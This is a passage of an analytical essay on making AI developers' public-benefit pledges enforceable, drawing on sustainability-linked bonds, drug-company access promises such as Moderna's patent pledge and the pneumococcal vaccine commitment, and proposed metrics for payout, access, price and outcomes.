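Enel could have chosen an easy target in 2021. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate goals, would have accepted up to 246 grams in 2023 as consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Enel emitted 229 grams in 2022, so it could have met a 246-gram target without making any progress in 2023.

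One of its later bonds requires much less. By the end of 2024, Enel had cut its emissions to 101 grams. In February 2025, it sold a €750 million bond with a target of 115 grams for 2027, which lets emissions rise by 14% before any penalty applies. Enel may not yet have had the verified figure for 2024, but the year was over. The bond also requires at least 80% of Enel's investment to meet the European Union's definition of sustainable activity, but Enel had already reported 84.8% for 2023. These targets protect lenders against backsliding, for instance if a drought cut hydroelectric output, but they don't require any improvement.

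Several other borrowers have missed targets. The table lists three of them alongside Enel, with figures from S&P Global (2023), Energy Connects' *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed* and Business Travel News Europe's *Air France KLM and Accor to pay bond penalties*.

| Borrower | Debt affected | Rise in interest rate | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Power Corporation, a Greek utility | €775 million | 0.5 points | About €4 million |
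| Enel | €5.75 billion and $4.75 billion | 0.25 points | About €25 million |
| L&Q, an English housing association | About $400 million | 0.125 points | About $500,000 |
| Accor, a French hotel group | €700 million | 0.25 points | €1.75 million |

Accor promised to cut two categories of emissions by 15% between 2019 and 2025. It missed both targets, and each carried a penalty of 0.125 points. The airline group Air France-KLM also missed its 2025 target. Two energy companies missed targets with other test dates. Italy's A2A missed its target, according to Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up*. Switzerland's Axpo fell short on renewable capacity for three bonds, according to Net Zero Investor's *Swiss energy producer Axpo misses SLB targets, triggers coupon step-up*.

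GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argued that early misses were evidence against the common belief that the targets are too easy. The misses show that some targets were falsifiable, but not how many. In 2026 the investment firm PIMCO said that most bonds with a 2025 test date were on track, according to Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition*. A high success rate could reflect real effort or undemanding targets.

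Borrowers may also respond to penalties by promising less. IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicted that they would set "more realistic" targets after a series of misses in 2025. If those targets are like Enel's 115 grams, companies will pay fewer penalties without cutting emissions any faster.

*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2026) provides the best evidence that the bonds are associated with real change. It found that after selling such a bond, companies cut emissions about seven percentage points a year faster than non-issuers. Companies that already plan deep cuts have the most to gain from these bonds, so some of this large difference would probably have appeared without them.

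### Who receives the penalty

The lenders receive the extra interest, so they gain when the company misses its target. After news that L&Q had missed its target, the price of these bonds rose relative to its other debt. Investors who had bought them to support a good cause made money because the target was missed, while the people it was meant to help received nothing.

One advantage of this arrangement is that lenders who gain from a missed target will check the figures and insist on payment. But they have no financial reason to press the company to succeed. One investor told IPE that events like Enel's might weaken borrowers' motivation to perform.

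Instead of paying investors more, a few contracts require the company to spend the money another way. Of the 322 incentives that Ul Haq and Doumbia recorded, seven require a donation and three require the purchase of carbon credits. The company chooses who receives the donation, which is a serious weakness because it could choose a charity it already supports and reduce its usual gift by the same amount, so that missing the target costs it nothing.

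The contract could prevent this by naming an independent recipient in advance and giving it the right to demand payment. That recipient would have the same reason as a lender to watch for a miss, so it should not also be the verifier. Lenders would no longer accept lower interest for the chance of collecting a penalty, so the borrower would lose one source of savings.

### From emissions to AI's value

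An AI developer could copy most of this contract. A public-benefit pledge could have a test date, a verifier and an automatic penalty, and a contract would stop the developer from changing the target on its own. Experience with the bonds also suggests some improvements. The target should be more demanding than the developer's latest result, and the penalty should grow with the size of the miss. The test should come early enough for the penalty to matter, and the developer should not be able to leave the contract before the test.

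The metric is much harder to copy. Enel measures its emissions in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a shared accounting standard that defines which emissions a company must count as its own, so two accountants with the same records should get nearly the same answer. In 2023 Enel's power stations emitted 32.7 million tonnes, and dividing that by the electricity they generated gives the 160 grams.

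There is no such standard for sharing the value of AI. An auditor could confirm that a developer had given schools 100,000 free accounts without knowing whether to value them at list price, at cost or at nothing. Raters could not settle whether a penalty was due if they disagreed about how to measure the same topic, as ESG raters do.

Payout is the main public benefit that already has an agreed measure, because ordinary accounting records how much money has left a company or fund, and when. A developer could therefore attach a penalty to a payout target now, but a target for wider access or better lives would first need agreed rules for counting. Those rules would also have to cover changes in what the company owns, since even under an established standard Enel could lower its emissions figure by selling power stations.

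## Drug companies' promises of access

A developer that promised wider access to AI would need a rule for counting the people who had gained access. Drug companies have faced this problem for longer. Many of their products are expensive even though they are cheap to make, and several companies have promised to supply them to people who could not otherwise afford them.

AstraZeneca and Moderna each made a promise that would last as long as the Covid-19 pandemic. Novartis offered medicines for chronic diseases at $1 a month, and researchers tested the offer in a randomised trial. GSK and Pfizer signed ten-year contracts to supply poorer countries, at a capped price, with a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of pneumonia.

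### AstraZeneca's no-profit vaccine

AstraZeneca said it would make no profit during the pandemic from the Covid-19 vaccine it developed with the University of Oxford. In October 2020 the Financial Times reported on a memorandum between the company and Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute. According to Business Recorder's *AstraZeneca could profit from COVID-19 vaccine as early as July*, the memorandum's "Pandemic Period" would continue past 1 July 2021 only if AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith", considered that the pandemic was not over.

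Under this clause, the period would end early unless AstraZeneca judged that the pandemic was continuing, so the company did not have to declare the pandemic over. The words "good faith" gave Fiocruz some protection, since few people could have honestly believed in July 2021 that the pandemic had ended. But to enforce them, Fiocruz might have had to sue a company whose vaccine it still needed.

Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, said the company would seek "expert guidance", including from global organisations, on when the pandemic was over (Science Chronicle (2021)). That did not commit AstraZeneca to follow the advice. Fiocruz later published a partly redacted version of its licence agreement with the company. The Access Campaign of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières welcomed the publication but warned that AstraZeneca could charge governments high prices after July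 2021. The public learned the limits of the company's simple promise from a newspaper report and the redacted agreement.

Fiocruz agreed to pay $300 million for 100 million doses, or $3 each, according to The Hindu's *Reneging on the 'no-profit pledge' to supply Oxford vaccine*. AstraZeneca also signed a $750 million agreement with Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. The agreement covered 300 million doses, or $2.50 each, though the money was also meant to support manufacturing and distribution.

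Neither figure shows whether AstraZeneca kept its no-profit promise, because profit depends on cost as well as price. A dose sold at $3 could make or lose money depending on which factory it came from. Accountants could also disagree about how much of the company's research and management costs to charge to the vaccine. The best public evidence is in AstraZeneca's results, which are roughly what an honest attempt to break even on the vaccine would produce. Fortune (2021) reported that the vaccine had slightly reduced the company's earnings during 2021 until the third quarter, when its effect became mildly positive.

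In November 2021, AstraZeneca announced that it would move to "modest profitability" as new orders came in. It still had hundreds of millions of doses to deliver at no profit that year under earlier agreements, and it expected for-profit sales to begin in earnest in 2022. Low-income countries could continue to buy at cost. Everyone else would get an "affordable pricing model", which the company did not define with a number.

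The World Health Organization (WHO) ended its Covid-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, almost 18 months after AstraZeneca's announcement. Measured against that date, the company stopped early, but it went on for four months longer than its memorandum with Fiocruz required. The Hindu had accused AstraZeneca of reneging before July 2021, which was premature because the company had only reserved a right to charge more. But the newspaper had identified a real flaw. Without an agreed end date, people could call the November announcement either a broken promise or generous.

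The low-income price lasted beyond AstraZeneca's own pandemic period because its agreement with Oxford required it. AstraZeneca needed Oxford's vaccine, so Oxford could obtain this term for people who had no part in the negotiation.

### Moderna's patent pledge

On 8 October 2020, Moderna, an American company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, published a pledge that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. This meant it would not sue them for using its patented inventions without permission. Moderna also offered to license the patents for the period after the pandemic.

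On 7 March 2022, Moderna issued what it called an update, which was more generous to poorer countries but less generous to everyone else. The company said it would now "never" enforce its patents over vaccines made solely for use in 92 low- and middle-income countries. Elsewhere, it wrote, supply was no longer a barrier, and it expected other companies to respect its patents or take a licence on commercially reasonable terms.

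That August, Moderna began suing Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, makers of the Comirnaty vaccine. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024) reports that Moderna brought cases in the United States and five European countries. In the British case, the first to reach a judgment, Pfizer and BioNTech used the pledge as a defence.

In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court of Justice considered three dates the parties had proposed for the end of Moderna's promise.

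| Proposed end | What happened then | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Britain had more vaccine than it could use | Moderna |
| 7 March 2022 | Moderna published its update | Moderna, as a fallback |
| 5 May 2023 | The WHO ended its emergency | Pfizer and BioNTech |

The earliest and latest dates are 22 months apart. Richards rejected July 2021 as the end of the pandemic. Moderna had argued that the pandemic ended in each country as vaccine supplies there became plentiful, but he thought a reasonable reader would understand a pandemic as a worldwide problem. A reader also would not have equated plentiful supply with the end of the pandemic, because when Moderna made the pledge, nobody knew how well vaccines would work or how many people would take them.

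He was not satisfied with the WHO date, because the pledge never mentioned the WHO's emergency. He found that the pledge contained no "algorithm" for fixing the end date with certainty. Manufacturers might be making large quantities every day and needed to know when they would start to infringe. If he had to choose between the two sides' definitions, he preferred the WHO's.

Richards read Moderna's pledge as reserving the company's right to change its mind even during the pandemic. The pledge ended with a long paragraph of standard wording about "forward-looking statements", which American companies include as protection against investor lawsuits over forecasts. The paragraph described such statements as "neither promises nor guarantees" and as current only on the day of publication. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that it concerned only investors, but Richards disagreed because it expressly covered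 Moderna's position on enforcing its patents.

The pledge still had some legal force. Richards found that its wording covered anyone making vaccines against the pandemic, so Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent to use its patents for 17 months, from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022. Moderna had argued that the pledge could not cover them because they were already developing their vaccine and believed they were using their own technology. But the consent was not a contract, and Moderna could withdraw it without notice. Pfizer and BioNTech had also accepted that they did not rely on the pledge when making their vaccine.

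A company might have had a stronger case if it had relied on Moderna's pledge not to sue, for example by building a factory in 2021. Richards noted that under American law the owner of a right can no longer withdraw a waiver once the other party has materially changed its position in reliance on it. But he doubted that the pledge was a waiver, so the company could still have lost.

Pfizer and BioNTech objected that a pledge Moderna could withdraw at will would not remove the barrier it was meant to. Richards answered that manufacturers could infer from the pledge that they were likely to get good terms if they asked Moderna for a contract. This is a sensible reading of the text, but it makes the pledge worth much less than it sounded, because a manufacturer must still negotiate a contract before it can safely invest.

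The same reasoning raises a doubt about Moderna's 2022 promise "never" to enforce the patents in 92 countries. If a company can withdraw any consent that isn't part of a contract, a manufacturer in one of those countries would be wise to ask Moderna to sign a contract.

Klos (2025) reports in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* that the pledge trial has concluded. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal in London upheld the patent that Comirnaty infringed, which covers a chemical change that makes the vaccine's mRNA more stable. Pfizer and BioNTech then asked the UK Supreme Court (2025) to hear a further appeal. In March 2025 a court in Düsseldorf had ordered the two companies to pay damages and disclose their profits, subject to appeal, but a court in The Hague revoked the Dutch part of the same patent.

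The European Patent Office revoked a second Moderna patent, on vaccines against respiratory viruses, in 2023, and an appeal board left the revocation in place in January 2026 (EPO's *T 0201/24 (Coronavirus vaccine/MODERNA)* (2026)). An American patent board also invalidated two Moderna patents in 2025 (Big Molecule Watch's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025)).

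These rulings decide whether Moderna's patents are valid, and so how much the pledge was worth, because a promise not to enforce an invalid patent benefits nobody. Moderna has asked for damages only on sales after 8 March 2022, so it has kept to the pledge for the period before it changed the terms. The British courts did not penalise it for the change, which allowed it to claim money from two competitors.

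### Novartis Access and the trial in Kenya

Novartis, a Swiss drug company, launched Novartis Access in Kenya in 2015. The programme offered 14 medicines for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma at $1 per month of treatment. Clinics paid this wholesale price, and Novartis did not control what they then charged patients.

Rockers and colleagues (2019) tested the programme in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole areas instead of individual patients. Randomising patients would have made little sense, because a clinic that stocks a cheap medicine can sell it to anyone. Clinics in four counties could buy the medicines at the Novartis Access price, and four other counties served as the comparison. *Phone-based monitoring to evaluate health policy and program implementation in Kenya* lists the eight counties as Embu, Kakamega, Kwale, Makueni, Narok,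 Nyeri, Samburu and West Pokot.

The researchers chose counties that were safe to visit and that bought medicines from the Mission for Essential Drugs and Supplies, which supplies many public and church-run clinics. They collected data on the availability and price of medicines from health facilities and patients' homes. To find the patients, they randomly picked ten roughly village-sized areas in each county, then picked households where an adult had a prescription for one of the targeted diseases (*Probability and amount of medicines expenditure according to health insurance status*). They also phoned households between visits to ask which medicines they had and what they had paid. The trial ended in February 2018 (*Household access to non-communicable disease medicines during universal health care roll-out*).

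After 15 months, clinics in the Novartis Access counties were more likely to stock two of the programme's medicines, amlodipine for high blood pressure and metformin for diabetes. A review, *Availability of essential medicines for non-communicable diseases*, gives odds ratios of 2.84 for amlodipine and 4.78 for metformin. If half the clinics would have stocked each medicine without the programme, those ratios would mean that about 74% stocked amlodipine and 83% stocked metformin with it. Across all the medicines in the programme, the trial found no significant change in availability or in what patients paid.

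Either of the two positive results could be due to luck, because a study that tests 14 medicines separately has about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" effect that way. The metformin result is strong enough that luck is a less likely explanation. The overall result is good evidence against a large early effect but much weaker evidence against a small or slow one. With only eight counties, the trial could have missed a modest improvement, and 15 months may be too short for clinics to change suppliers.

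Novartis could have made the programme look successful by publishing delivery figures. If clinics in the four counties had bought 50,000 monthly treatments from Novartis, but 40,000 of them replaced similar medicines the clinics would have bought from other manufacturers, only 10,000 would have been additional. The researchers avoided this error by counting equivalent medicines from any manufacturer, so switching brands did not register as an improvement.

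Delivery figures also would not have shown what patients paid. A clinic that used to pay $3 for a month of treatment and now pays $1 may keep charging $4 and spend the difference on staff. That might be a good use of the money, but a patient who could not afford $4 still can't. Without the four comparison counties, Novartis might also have taken credit for improvements happening across Kenya anyway.

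Novartis kept its promise if it sold the medicines at $1. The trial tested whether patients could find and afford them, which was the purpose of the promise. A pledge to charge clinics $1 is easy to check but may achieve little. It would be much harder to meet a pledge to raise availability by ten percentage points more than in comparison counties without improving patients' access.

Clinics may have needed something other than a low wholesale price. The same review describes a different approach in western Kenya, where pharmacies received an initial stock of medicines, sold them at a small markup and used the income to buy more. The availability of eight heart medicines rose from less than 30% to at least 90%. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the improvement was very large. The result suggests that a company with a fixed budget might have improved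 access more by keeping medicines in stock than by cutting its price further.

### A binding contract for pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a pilot Advance Market Commitment (AMC) for vaccines against pneumococcus, which the WHO estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The economist Michael Kremer had proposed AMCs in 2000. Donors promise in advance to add to the price of a vaccine for poor countries, which gives companies a reason to develop it and build factories. In return, the companies accept a limit on what they may charge.

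The limit matters because a company that has already developed a vaccine often sets a price far above the cost of making another dose (NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*). Without it, the company could collect a subsidy and still charge poor countries as much as before.

Under one of the contracts, GSK agreed in December 2011 to supply 18 million doses a year for ten years from 2014, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In exchange, Gavi allocated it 9% of the fund, or $135 million. This implies that the whole fund corresponded to 200 million doses a year, and that each company's share depended on how many of those doses it promised to supply.

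| GSK's 2011 contract | |
|---|---|
| Doses over ten years | 180 million |
| Revenue at $3.50 a dose | $630 million |
| Top-up from the fund | $135 million |
| Total | $765 million |
| Average per dose | $4.25 |

The contracts signed in 2010 and 2011 together secured 96 million doses a year from 2014 to 2020. The next two contracts, which followed a call for offers in August 2012, included the first cut in the starting price of $3.50 a dose. By June 2020 the Serum Institute of India had agreed to supply the vaccine at $2 a dose, 43% below the starting price (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (2020)).

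*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines were developed and more than 150 million children immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer was assessing his own idea, but the number of children immunised doesn't depend on his judgement, because Gavi and the governments it supports keep vaccination records. The number of lives saved is a model's estimate of what the vaccine achieved. It doesn't measure what the advance market commitment added, because some of those children would have received a vaccine without the commitment.

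Whether the donors overpaid depends partly on that missing baseline. Critics argue that the fund gave large subsidies to companies that hardly needed them. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and GSK and Pfizer were already far along in developing newer versions before they signed. When Gavi awarded the Serum Institute $75 million in June 2020, $262 million of the fund was left, according to the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) Access Campaign (2020). About $1.24 billion, or 83%, had therefore gone to GSK and Pfizer. MSF had called on both companies to lower their prices for governments and humanitarian organisations.

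The Serum Institute's $2 price partly supports the critics, since GSK's 180 million doses would have cost $270 million less at that price. But the Serum Institute offered it about a decade after the first contracts, and many children would have died if buyers in 2010 had waited for it. The critics' case would be strongest if GSK and Pfizer would have built the same factories for a smaller subsidy. Only the companies knew their costs well enough to say whether they would have, and the donors had fixed the size of the fund before negotiating the contracts.

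Even if the donors overpaid the companies, that would not make the AMC a bad purchase. If the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, the $1.5 billion comes to about $2,100 per life, on top of the ordinary price of the doses. If nine-tenths of those children would have survived without the AMC, the cost rises to about $21,000 per additional life saved, which most governments would still consider cheap.

The AMC's main strength as a promise was that it bound both sides. It prevented donors from withdrawing the money when budgets tightened and manufacturers from stopping supply when richer customers offered more. A company earned the subsidy by delivering doses, so it lost money if it failed to deliver, without anyone having to prove bad faith. The penalties in Enel's bonds were also automatic, but they were far smaller relative to the business involved.

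### What the Access to Medicine Index can show

The Access to Medicine Index covers many promises at once. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, has used it since 2008 to rank large drug companies on what they do to make their products available in low- and middle-income countries. Governments, charities and an investment firm pay for the index. Its tenth edition came out on 10 November 2026.

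The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* applies 29 indicators to 20 companies, covering 84 diseases and 113 countries. Governance counts for 15% of the score, research and development for 30%, and product delivery for 55%. A company with full marks for governance and none elsewhere would score only 0.75 out of 5.

The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking* placed Novartis first in 2026 with a score of 3.86 and GSK second with 3.73. AstraZeneca rose to third with 3.28, Pfizer fell from fourth to eighth with 2.96, and AbbVie came last with 1.29. Companies now have access plans for 69% of their late-stage products, more than three times the share in 2018.

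The foundation drops an indicator once nearly every company satisfies it. For 2026 it removed the indicator for having a company-wide access strategy because all 20 companies had one. This keeps companies from earning credit for routine practices, but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Its indicator on "patient reach", the number of people who receive a company's products, is close to a good metric. A company must publish the equation and assumptions behind its number, set a measurable goal with a date, and report every year with the figures broken down, for example by region or country income. The equation matters because a company that sells 1.2 million monthly packs might have treated 100,000 people for a year or 1.2 million people for a month.

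Novartis set such a goal when it promised to increase the number of patients it reached in poorer countries by at least 200%, to 1.6 million, by 2025. It said it had done so in 2023 (PharmaVoice). It has also sold bonds tied to access targets. But reaching the goal two years early may mean that the company did well or that the goal was easy, and a count of patients does not measure how many would have received an equivalent medicine anyway.

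The Index has similar limits. The foundation's 2024 findings on patient reach relied on data the companies submitted, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pharma companies must prioritize patient reach, report says* (2024). In 2026 the foundation wrote that most companies reported reaching more patients but that "limited granular reporting" made the impact hard to assess (Access to Medicine Foundation's *Pharmaceutical companies are showing what's possible on access to medicine*).

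The 2026 method also no longer requires companies to measure and report health outcomes under the patient-reach indicator. There is a reasonable case for this, because a drug company can rarely separate its own effect on a country's health from those of doctors, governments and other companies, and might report doubtful estimates. Yet the Access to Medicine Foundation's *20 years of the Index* describes a growing emphasis on measurable outcomes, and includes reaching the intended patients among them. Reaching patients is an output, and measuring the outcome means finding out whether they recover, or would have found the medicine elsewhere. A ranking of 20 companies cannot establish that across 113 countries, given that the Kenyan trial needed several years to study one programme in eight counties.

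### How the four promises compare

| | Who defined the ending | Who measured | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's no-profit vaccine | AstraZeneca, in "good faith" | AstraZeneca, in its accounts | Reputation; possible claims from buyers with contracts |
| Moderna's patent pledge | Moderna, which could change its mind | Courts, years later | The right to damages for sales made before it withdrew its consent |
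| Novartis Access | Novartis, which ran the programme | Outside researchers | Reputation |
| Pneumococcal AMC | The contracts, most of them for about ten years | Gavi and UNICEF, which bought the doses, and outside evaluators | Lost payments and claims for breach of contract |

AstraZeneca and Moderna both tied their promises to the pandemic and kept some power to decide when it had ended. Both had a financial interest in declaring it over early and could find honest reasons to do so. By July 2021, vaccine supply in Britain far exceeded demand, so Moderna's argument that its patents were no longer keeping anyone there from a vaccine was not absurd. A company in this position can, without lying, wait until it knows what each reasonable definition of the end would cost and then choose the one that suits it.

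Moderna could have avoided the dispute with one sentence promising not to enforce its patents until the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over. But the emergency lasted well beyond the shortage in rich countries, and a company that expects to be bound for too long may promise less or nothing. A better pledge would have set two end points in advance, one for countries with enough vaccine and a later one for the rest, with an outside body deciding when each country had enough. Moderna's 2022 update made a similar distinction between countries, but the company chose the date and the terms after it knew how the market had developed.

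The advance market commitment (AMC) for pneumococcal vaccines had a fixed fund, fixed quantities and dates, and an independent buyer that would notice a missing shipment. It did not depend on anyone declaring pneumonia over. Its weakness was the price, which donors had to set before they knew what the vaccine would cost to make.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies have similar economics to drug companies. Developing a new vaccine or a leading AI model is very expensive, while supplying it to one more person costs little by comparison. A company can therefore charge poor users far less than rich ones and still cover the cost of serving them. Drug companies use patents to stop others from making their products, and most leading AI developers get similar control by keeping their models' weights secret. Either kind of company can widen access by cutting its price or by letting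 others supply the product.

An AI developer that publishes a model's weights makes a firmer commitment than Moderna did. Moderna withdrew its consent with a statement on its website. A developer can keep its next model closed, but it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing weights also means giving up the ability to stop misuse, which a company that shares a vaccine patent hardly has to consider. Free accounts are closer to Moderna's pledge, because the developer can end or restrict them at any time.

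A child who has had the full course of pneumococcal vaccine usually needs no more of it, but an AI developer keeps spending money on each user because a chatbot uses computing power every time it answers a question. A developer could keep a promise of a million free accounts while cutting how much each person may use or moving them all to an older model. A contract for AI access would have to specify the amount of use and the quality of the model as well as the number of users.

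The most serious difference between vaccines and AI accounts is that an account has no standard effect. Trials show roughly how much protection a course of vaccine provides, so the AMC could pay for doses and leave health outcomes out of the contract. The donors could specify the vaccine they wanted in advance, and UNICEF could count the vials. One pupil may use an AI account to learn algebra, another may use it to avoid learning algebra, and a third may never use it. The number of accounts is therefore a much weaker measure of benefit than the number of doses, and access metrics for AI need to cover use and results as well.

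In Kenya, counting deliveries was not enough to measure benefit, even for medicines. An AI developer could copy the Kenyan trial by starting a free programme in randomly chosen districts a year before the others and having outside researchers compare pupils' results or workers' wages. This would cost the developer little, since most large programmes start in stages anyway. People in the comparison districts could use other free chatbots, which would shrink the measured effect. That would still be a fair result for a pledge about additional benefit, because it would show how little the programme added to what people could already get. The developer might also replace its model several times before a 15-month trial ended.

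Some AI developers' promises also depend on events that the developers can interpret themselves. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a rival and assist it applies when that rival comes close to AGI, and the 2023 White House commitments last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect. For promises tied to the pandemic, a judge could at least use the date the WHO announced. No comparable body decides when a company has come close to AGI, so a developer that ties a promise to that event would have to name the people who will decide and give them access to its unreleased models.

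## Metrics and failure conditions for sharing AI's value

An AI developer can share money, company stock, access to its models, low prices, or improvements in people's lives. Each can have a written formula.

| Metric | Formula | Data needed | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | Money paid to outside recipients, minus any that returns to the company, divided by the fund's average assets | Bank records, grant agreements, a valuation of the fund | A financial auditor |
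| Shares transferred | All shares given permanently to bodies that the company, its founders and its staff do not control, divided by all the company's shares | Share register, transfer agreements, the recipients' governing rules | An auditor and a lawyer |
| Access | Adults in a group who use a capable model free or cheaply, divided by all adults in that group | Household surveys, usage logs, test scores by language | A statistical office or university survey team |
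| Price | What eligible buyers pay, divided by the lowest price any commercial customer pays for the same service | Contracts and invoices, including rebates | An auditor who keeps the prices confidential |
| Outcome | Change among people offered a programme, minus the change in a comparison group | Measurements of both groups before and after | Outside researchers |

### Money and shares

Payout is the easiest of the five to check, but a company can inflate it by counting grants that its founders still control or that return to it as revenue. Suppose a fund with average assets of $20 billion reports $1.2 billion in grants, or 6%. If $300 million of that went to a donor-advised fund that the founders direct, and charities spent another $100 million of it on the company's subscriptions, only $800 million counts, or 4%.

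A sensible failure condition is an average payout below 5% of assets a year over any three-year period. The 5% rate comes from American law on private foundations. Averaging prevents a fund that gives steadily from failing just because the share price rose suddenly. If the fund holds unlisted shares, the company benefits from a low valuation because it reduces the payout needed to pass, so the auditor should commission an independent valuation.

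A promise of shares suits a company with little cash. The easiest way to game such a pledge is to give the shares permanently to a foundation whose board the founders appoint, so the verifier has to read the foundation's rules as well as the share register. The pledge should fail if the donated shares are below the promised percentage on the deadline or on any later anniversary, so the company has to donate more when it issues new shares.

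The company should report the shares given to charities separately from the money those charities spend. Adding the two together would count the same gift twice, once when a charity receives the shares and again when it sells them and spends the money.

### Access and price

An access metric needs to define a capable model, use, and the people who should benefit. A company could call a model capable if it scores at least 90% as high as the company's best paid model on agreed tests in the user's language. It could count people as users if they use the model on at least four days a month. The language condition matters because some languages have little digital text for training models. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where these are the main languages, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access.

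Publishing a model's weights alone would not meet this definition. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes an open licence from real access, since many people lack the computing power and expertise to run a model they are free to download. A service that answers by text message or voice call should count, though, if the model behind it is good enough. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that such low-cost tools can reach people with basic phones and unreliable electricity.

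A company can most easily game an access target by recruiting users where it is cheapest to do so. If it promises 30 million users in poorer countries, it could meet the target with 29.5 million in the big cities of middle-income countries and half a million in all low-income countries combined. The failure condition should therefore apply to each group separately. For example, the pledge could fail if fewer than 5% of adults in any listed country or language group are users by the end of 2028.

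A pledged discount should be measured against the lowest commercial price, because a company can raise its list price and then advertise a large discount. Suppose the list price for a certain amount of use is $10 and the biggest corporate customer has negotiated $4. A charity with a "50% discount" pays $5, 25% more than the corporation. A sensible pledge would count as broken if, in any quarter, any eligible buyer paid more than half the lowest commercial price.

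The company might make the commercial version slightly different, so that no two customers buy "the same service". The contract should let the verifier choose the nearest equivalent. It should also set a minimum quantity, or the company could offer a very low price and sell almost nothing at it.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of AI use by country. The 2025 figures below come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The latest figures, released on 21 September 2026, come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is broadly the richer countries and the Global South the poorer ones.

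| Period | Working-age people using AI, North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the two regions have grown at almost the same rate relative to where they started. Between the last two quarters, the gap rose by half a percentage point while the ratio between the regions fell slightly. A company that had promised to "narrow the divide" could therefore claim success using the ratio or admit failure using the gap.

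*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on anonymised activity on Microsoft's products, adjusted for differences in device access and mobile use across 147 economies. The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The published definition sets no minimum amount of use, so one question to a chatbot may count as much as daily work. The regional totals also don't show who paid, how good the model was, or which company supplied it. They can provide a baseline for a pledge but can't show whether one developer kept it.

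Anthropic (2026) publishes an index, covering only Claude, that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per person. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6 and Nigeria at 0.2, a 23-fold difference. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that, across countries, 1% higher income per person was associated with a score about 0.7% higher. As of November 2025, Anthropic saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up.

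Anthropic keeps adding to this series and last updated its Economic Index dashboard in June 2026, but the index would make a poor target because it compares shares. If Claude use doubled everywhere, Nigeria would still score 0.2, and its score could fall even while more Nigerians used Claude. Measuring an access pledge requires the number of users in each country, which Anthropic could publish alongside the index.

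OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, which its staff wrote with the Harvard economist David Deming, found that use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. This is compatible with the widening gap that Microsoft reported. If use rises from 1% to 2% of people in a poor country and from 30% to 36% in a rich one, it has grown five times as fast in the poor country, but the gap between them has widened from 29 to 34 percentage points.

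### Measured outcomes

Access to AI does not reliably improve people's lives. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* finds that countries differ sharply in their ability to turn AI into productivity, jobs and better public services because they have different levels of electricity, skills and institutional capacity. A developer that promises better lives therefore has to measure whether lives improve, preferably by starting its programme in randomly chosen districts, as researchers did with cheap medicines in Kenya.

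A company can game an outcome metric by measuring 20 things and publishing only the one that improved. Naming one main outcome in advance prevents this. Setting a failure condition is harder, because a company that promised a three-point rise in test scores and measured a two-point rise might just have had an unlucky sample. The pledge could fail outright if the researchers cannot publish their results by a stated date. If they publish and the whole range of plausible effects lies below the promised gain, the programme should stop counting towards the company's access targets.

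Some projects are too small or too unusual for a trial. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) proposes auditing them through interviews about who governs them, how they are supposed to work, and what social, environmental and economic effects they have had. This would expose many empty "AI for good" claims. But the audit is meant to inform public debate and is not offered as a certificate, so a contract could not easily attach a penalty to the result.

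### Whether ordinary use counts as public benefit

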